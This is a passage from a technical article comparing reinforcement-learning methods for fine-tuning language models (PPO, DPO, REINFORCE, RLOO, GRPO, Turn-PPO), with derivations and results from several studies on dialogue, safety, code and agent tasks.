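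$$E\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

A good baseline only makes the updates less noisy. PPO's value model provides one at every token, while the simpler methods use one for the whole answer:

- ReMax uses the reward of the answer the policy writes when it always picks the most probable token.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples $k$ answers and compares each with the average of the other $k-1$.
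- GRPO also samples a group of answers. It subtracts the group's average reward $\mu$ from each reward $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$, which gives $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/s$.

Suppose four answers to the career prompt score 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the answer made of the most probable tokens scores 0.9.

| Score | ReMax | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +1.10 | +1.33 | +1.47 |
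| 1.2 | +0.30 | +0.27 | +0.29 |
| 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.53 | −0.59 |
| 0.2 | −0.70 | −1.07 | −1.18 |

ReMax would normally sample only one of the four. RLOO and GRPO give these answers advantages in the same proportions, but they scale advantages differently across prompts. If the scores were 1.10, 1.02, 0.96 and 0.92, RLOO's advantages would be ten times smaller, while GRPO's would stay the same. GRPO therefore learns as much from a tiny gap, which may be noise in the reward model, as from a large one. If all four answers score the same, neither method learns anything from the prompt.

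Small groups give noisy baselines. If the rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, RLOO's advantages with $k$ answers per prompt have variance $\sigma^2 k/(k-1)$. This is $2\sigma^2$ with two answers, $1.33\sigma^2$ with four and $1.07\sigma^2$ with sixteen, so most of the reduction in variance comes from the first few extra answers.

All three methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, so a bad idea in a good answer becomes more likely along with the rest.

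### REINFORCE and RLOO against PPO

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO guards against highly variable updates, which are mostly not a problem in RLHF. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates should vary less than those of a model learning to control a simulated robot from random weights. They also see little reason to estimate the value of unfinished answers when only finished ones get a score.

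The first experiments changed PPO itself, using Llama 7B and Anthropic's preference data. The reward improved steadily as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1, so PPO did best when it relied least on the value model's later predictions. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference.

They then compared finished models on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose each model's answers over the reference summaries or the preferred answers in the dialogue data. "Policy gradient" is PPO with $\lambda$ set to 1 and without the clip or the probability ratio.

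| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, 4 answers per prompt | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

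RLOO did better than PPO and DPO in all three settings. But RLOO with four answers generates four times as much text per prompt as a method that samples one, so comparing PPO with REINFORCE is fairer. REINFORCE also beat PPO in all three settings, but it did worse than DPO on both dialogue tests.

PPO's 32.0% looks like the result of a poor run. Its answers on that task averaged 16.5 tokens, about one short sentence, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO with four answers. The policy-gradient version scored 20 points higher than PPO, although the two methods are similar. Since clipping hardly mattered in the earlier test, much of the gap probably comes from $\lambda$ or another setting. A better-tuned PPO might have come much closer to REINFORCE.

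Ahmadian and colleagues also made the rewards noisier and strengthened the KL penalty. RLOO was more robust to these changes than RAFT, which learns only from the top-ranked answer and so does worse when noise changes the ranking. These tests didn't include PPO, so they don't show that RLOO is less sensitive than PPO. The study also didn't examine over-optimization or use human judges.

In an experiment by its developers, ReMax reached about the same reward as PPO, which also suggests that chat models can be trained without a value model. On long mathematical reasoning, however, ByteDance's models did worse when the policy's $\lambda$ was 1. A value model may help more when an answer has thousands of tokens instead of sixty.

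### DPO's loss

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as PPO. For a given reward $r$, the policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the other symbols are as before. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

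DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -E\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer $y_w$ has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between them into a predicted chance that the labeller prefers $y_w$, as in the reward model's loss. At the start both logarithms are zero, so the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

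With $\beta$ at 0.1, a prediction of 90% requires the two logarithms to differ by 22. In a pair of 150-token answers, this means raising the probability of each preferred token by only about 8% and lowering that of each rejected token by about 7%. A pair's influence on the update shrinks as the prediction improves, and at 90% it is a fifth of what it was at the start.

The loss depends only on the difference between the logarithms. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss still falls, from 0.69 to 0.62. The probability taken from both answers then goes to answers nobody has labelled.

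### A counterexample with three answers

Xu and colleagues, whose PPO experiments on batch size appear earlier, based their theoretical case against DPO on this property. They consider a prompt with three possible answers and one comparison, in which a labeller prefers answer A to answer B.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimizes DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
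| PPO's best policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for A and B, DPO's loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This loss is at its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ isn't, so a policy that writes C 90% of the time and A 10% does as well as one that always writes A. PPO can't learn to write C, because the reference model gives C zero probability and the KL penalty for writing it would be infinite.

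The example proves that DPO's loss has more possible solutions than PPO's objective, and that some of them are bad. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the reward model fits the data, every policy PPO can find with it also minimizes DPO's loss. Both results describe ideal solutions, so we can't use them to predict which solution training will reach.

In this small case, training should avoid the bad solution. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score $z$, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^z$. Then $\log(a/b)$ equals $z_A - z_B$, and the loss doesn't involve $z_C$. Gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's alone, so C could not become more likely. But a language model has no separate score for each answer, so an update meant for A and B can also change C.

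Xu and colleagues tested a small neural network with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some unlabelled answers too high a reward, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting this.

PPO's protection in the three-answer example depends on the reference model giving C a probability of exactly zero, which real language models don't do. Suppose the reference probability of C is 0.001 and the reward model overrates C by one point relative to A. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy multiplies C's odds against A by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and writes C about 98% of the time. PPO with a faulty reward model can therefore fail in much the same way as DPO does in the counterexample.

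### PPO and DPO on dialogue, safety and code

The experiments in the same paper are more useful for judging trained models. Xu and colleagues also tested iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. This requires the rollouts that DPO was designed to avoid.

The dialogue and safety tests used Llama 2 7B, and the programming tests used Code Llama 34B. On CodeContest, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem and could submit ten that passed the public tests.

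| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety data, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety data, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

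On dialogue, human judges preferred PPO's answers to DPO's by 45 to 29, with 26 ties. They preferred PPO to iterative DPO by only 38 to 33. GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO by 42 to 30 on 100 prompts, a gap that chance would produce about one time in five. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on only about 60% of the comparisons.

DPO's safety figures depend heavily on the data. Training first on safe answers from the dataset raised its share of safe answers from 55.4% to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, with a helpfulness score of +2.46, higher than PPO's in the table. Dropping pairs in which both were safe as well gave the 95.8% in the table but removed most of the helpfulness. PPO reached 99.5% without any of these changes, so it was less sensitive to a mismatch between the starting model and the preference data.

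The same thing happened with code. When training started from the pretrained 13-billion-parameter model instead of the SFT model, PPO's average on APPS fell from 15.1% to 13.8%, while DPO's fell from 12.8% to 0.24%.

PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With the 7B Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than SFT's 30.0%. Iterative DPO solved 20.9%.

Xu and colleagues did not treat DPO and PPO equally. They tried several batch sizes for DPO and reported the best result, but they gave PPO more passes through the data, with five instead of two on dialogue and 16 instead of one on code. They also kept PPO's best checkpoint on validation data. They stopped DPO after one pass on code because training was making it worse, and by then the CodeContest model was writing meaningless fragments. That model's score of zero shows that DPO can break a working model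 at these settings. A lower learning rate might have prevented that, but it probably would not have closed the 22-point gap.

### The same labels for both methods

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a better-matched comparison. Both methods started from the same 13-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 2, and used the same labelled pairs, at most 60,908 from each dataset. DPO trained directly on the pairs, while PPO used the dataset's prompts and a reward model trained on the pairs. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 56.8.

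| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, AI labels | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, AI labels | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. Its largest advantage was in coding (2.9 points), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Nearly all of its 2.3-point advantage in safety came from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO had made the model much less safe.

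The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Moving from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised PPO's average score by 6.3 points, nine times the average gain from replacing DPO with PPO. With DPO, averaging UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness worked slightly better than using its overall score (61.0 compared with 60.3).

Both methods used the same preference labels, but PPO needed more compute, and Ivison and colleagues found that its KL weight needed tuning. Developers have to decide whether PPO's 0.7-point advantage is worth the extra compute and tuning.

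They also tested how much PPO gains from unlabelled prompts. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, PPO raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. But adding unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix didn't help overall. When they tried this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

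### Small models in 2026

The results from Xu, Ivison, Ahmadian and their colleagues date from the first half of 2024 and come from models that are now old. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) is a more recent comparison of several methods on small models. The scores are averages over eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and writing.

| Model | Base model | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
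|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.69 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.36 | 6.23 |

PPO was the best of these three methods on SmolLM and the worst on Llama. On a third model, all three scored within 0.04 points of each other. With gaps this small, a few more trials of the learning rate could easily change the order. The only large change came from ORPO, a supervised method that needs no reference model. It reduced Llama's score to 2.12, so removing parts from a training method doesn't guarantee stability.

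Much other recent work compares DPO with its own variants. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under an assumption that DPO's derivation leaves implicit. It proposes a replacement called CPO, which won 25.15% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 24.60% for DPO. A gain of about half a point over DPO is little help to a developer deciding whether to use PPO.

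### GRPO's collapse in search agents

PPO's reputation has changed. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clipped updates as stable, and researchers who train agents increasingly treat GRPO as the unstable method.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions by writing search queries and reading the results, sometimes several times. They used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, each with and without instruction tuning, and rewarded correct final answers. Under GRPO, all four runs collapsed within 300 steps.

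In one run, the probability of correct responses stayed flat at first, then began to slip while the reward was still rising. It declined slowly between steps 60 and 120. After that it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward fell. Deng and colleagues also took the model at different points in training and applied a single GRPO update for each question. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions.

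Their explanation is that wrong responses often begin well. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong responses found the same documents as a correct response had. GRPO still penalises those searches, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. If one of five responses is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2 and each of the others −0.5. If three of the wrong responses began with a good query, GRPO makes those queries less likely, and because they resemble the query in the correct response, that one may become less likely too. The model then assigns lower probabilities to its responses, and these unlikely responses produce larger gradients, which lower the probabilities further.

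The repair adds a penalty whenever an update lowers the probability of a search query or other step in a response with a non-negative advantage. At a weight of 0.01, it only delayed one collapse from about step 200 to step 220. At 0.2, or 0.3 for one of the models, training stayed stable in all four cases. Deng and colleagues generated their rollouts with vLLM, so mismatched software may have contributed to the collapses. But the penalty stopped them without changing the software, so the falling probabilities were an important part of the cause.

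The evidence about PPO is weaker. Deng and colleagues cite the developers of Search-R1, the system their work builds on, for the finding that PPO is steadier under comparable settings. Those developers also reported the PPO and GRPO scores below. Each score is the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question sets, and the GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse.

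| Qwen2.5 model | PPO | GRPO | Repaired GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3% | 31.2% | 44.0% |
| 3B instruct | 32.5% | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| 7B base | 43.1% | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B instruct | 38.5% | 39.6% | 48.3% |

GRPO was slightly ahead of PPO in three of the four cases, although its runs later failed. It may still have been the better choice in those cases for a developer who saves checkpoints. The repaired version of GRPO beat both, but nobody made similar repairs to PPO, so the last column doesn't show that GRPO at its best is better than PPO at its best.

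PPO isn't immune on this kind of task either, since it also collapsed on Search-R1 in the EasyPPO experiments.

### Turn-PPO

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO and PPO directly on two tasks that take many turns. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model has to find and buy a suitable product. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, it has to push boxes to marked squares, and a bad move can't always be undone.

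GRPO crashed in three of five settings. Li and colleagues tried several repairs in the setting where it crashed most often. Neither removing the division by the standard deviation nor dropping the KL penalty helped. Using fewer rollouts per question and more questions per batch only delayed the crash. They blame GRPO's use of a single advantage for all turns and the noise in comparing rollouts when the environment responds differently each time.

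Ordinary PPO finished all five runs. Li and colleagues then changed it to treat each turn as one action instead of each token. The value model makes one prediction per turn, after reading the latest message from the environment. In the simplest case, the advantage of turn $n$ is the change in that prediction:

$$A_n = V(s_{n+1}) - V(s_n)$$

Here $s_n$ is everything up to the start of the model's response in turn $n$. Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 0.3 at the start of a shopping task, 0.6 after a good search and 0.2 after a click on the wrong product. The search then gets an advantage of +0.3 and the click gets −0.4. GRPO would give both turns the same advantage.

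Working by turns also makes $\lambda$ easier to set, because the final reward fades over a few turns instead of thousands of tokens. In a five-turn task with a $\lambda$ of 0.9, the final reward keeps 66% of its weight at the first turn. Li and colleagues report that token-level PPO had to keep both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ at 1 on these tasks.

| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO by token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
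| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

GRPO scored about the same as token-level PPO when its training did not collapse. Turn-PPO's gains on WebShop are small enough to be due to chance, but its gains on Sokoban are larger.

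PPO and GRPO used the same number of rollouts, clip range and policy learning rate. On WebShop, though, GRPO's 256 rollouts covered only 16 questions, while PPO's covered 256. PPO also required an additional value model. The number of questions can't explain the Sokoban crashes, because both methods used 16 rollouts per question there.

The paper also supports the usual complaint that PPO is hard to tune. Li and colleagues found both of its learning rates "highly sensitive", and slight changes could make training unstable or cause it to fail completely. The value model needed a rate five to ten times higher than the policy's. PPO was the more robust method only after they had found settings that worked. They describe no similar search over GRPO's learning rate, so tuning might also have prevented some of its crashes.

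### Which tasks favor a value model

The simpler methods have mostly done better than PPO on tasks with short answers, though REINFORCE and RLOO were compared with a doubtful PPO baseline. GRPO has also worked on long mathematical problems, both for DeepSeek's R1 and in the VeXact experiments, where training was steady once the software matched.

Tasks with several turns are different because one response contains separate decisions, some good and some bad, and the environment's replies show whether the task is going well. A value model can use those replies, unlike a single score for the whole response. This would explain why PPO did better in the agent experiments of December 2025. But the value model has to be reasonably accurate, and PPO's collapse in the EasyPPO experiments suggests that it often isn't.

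The explanation has not been fully tested, because these studies don't separate the effect of the value model from the effects of task, reward and tuning. Studies that favor RLOO or REINFORCE used short answers and learned rewards, while those that favor PPO over GRPO used agents and rewards computed by a program. None of these studies gave PPO, GRPO and RLOO the same number of tuning runs, the same computing budget and several seeds on both kinds of task.
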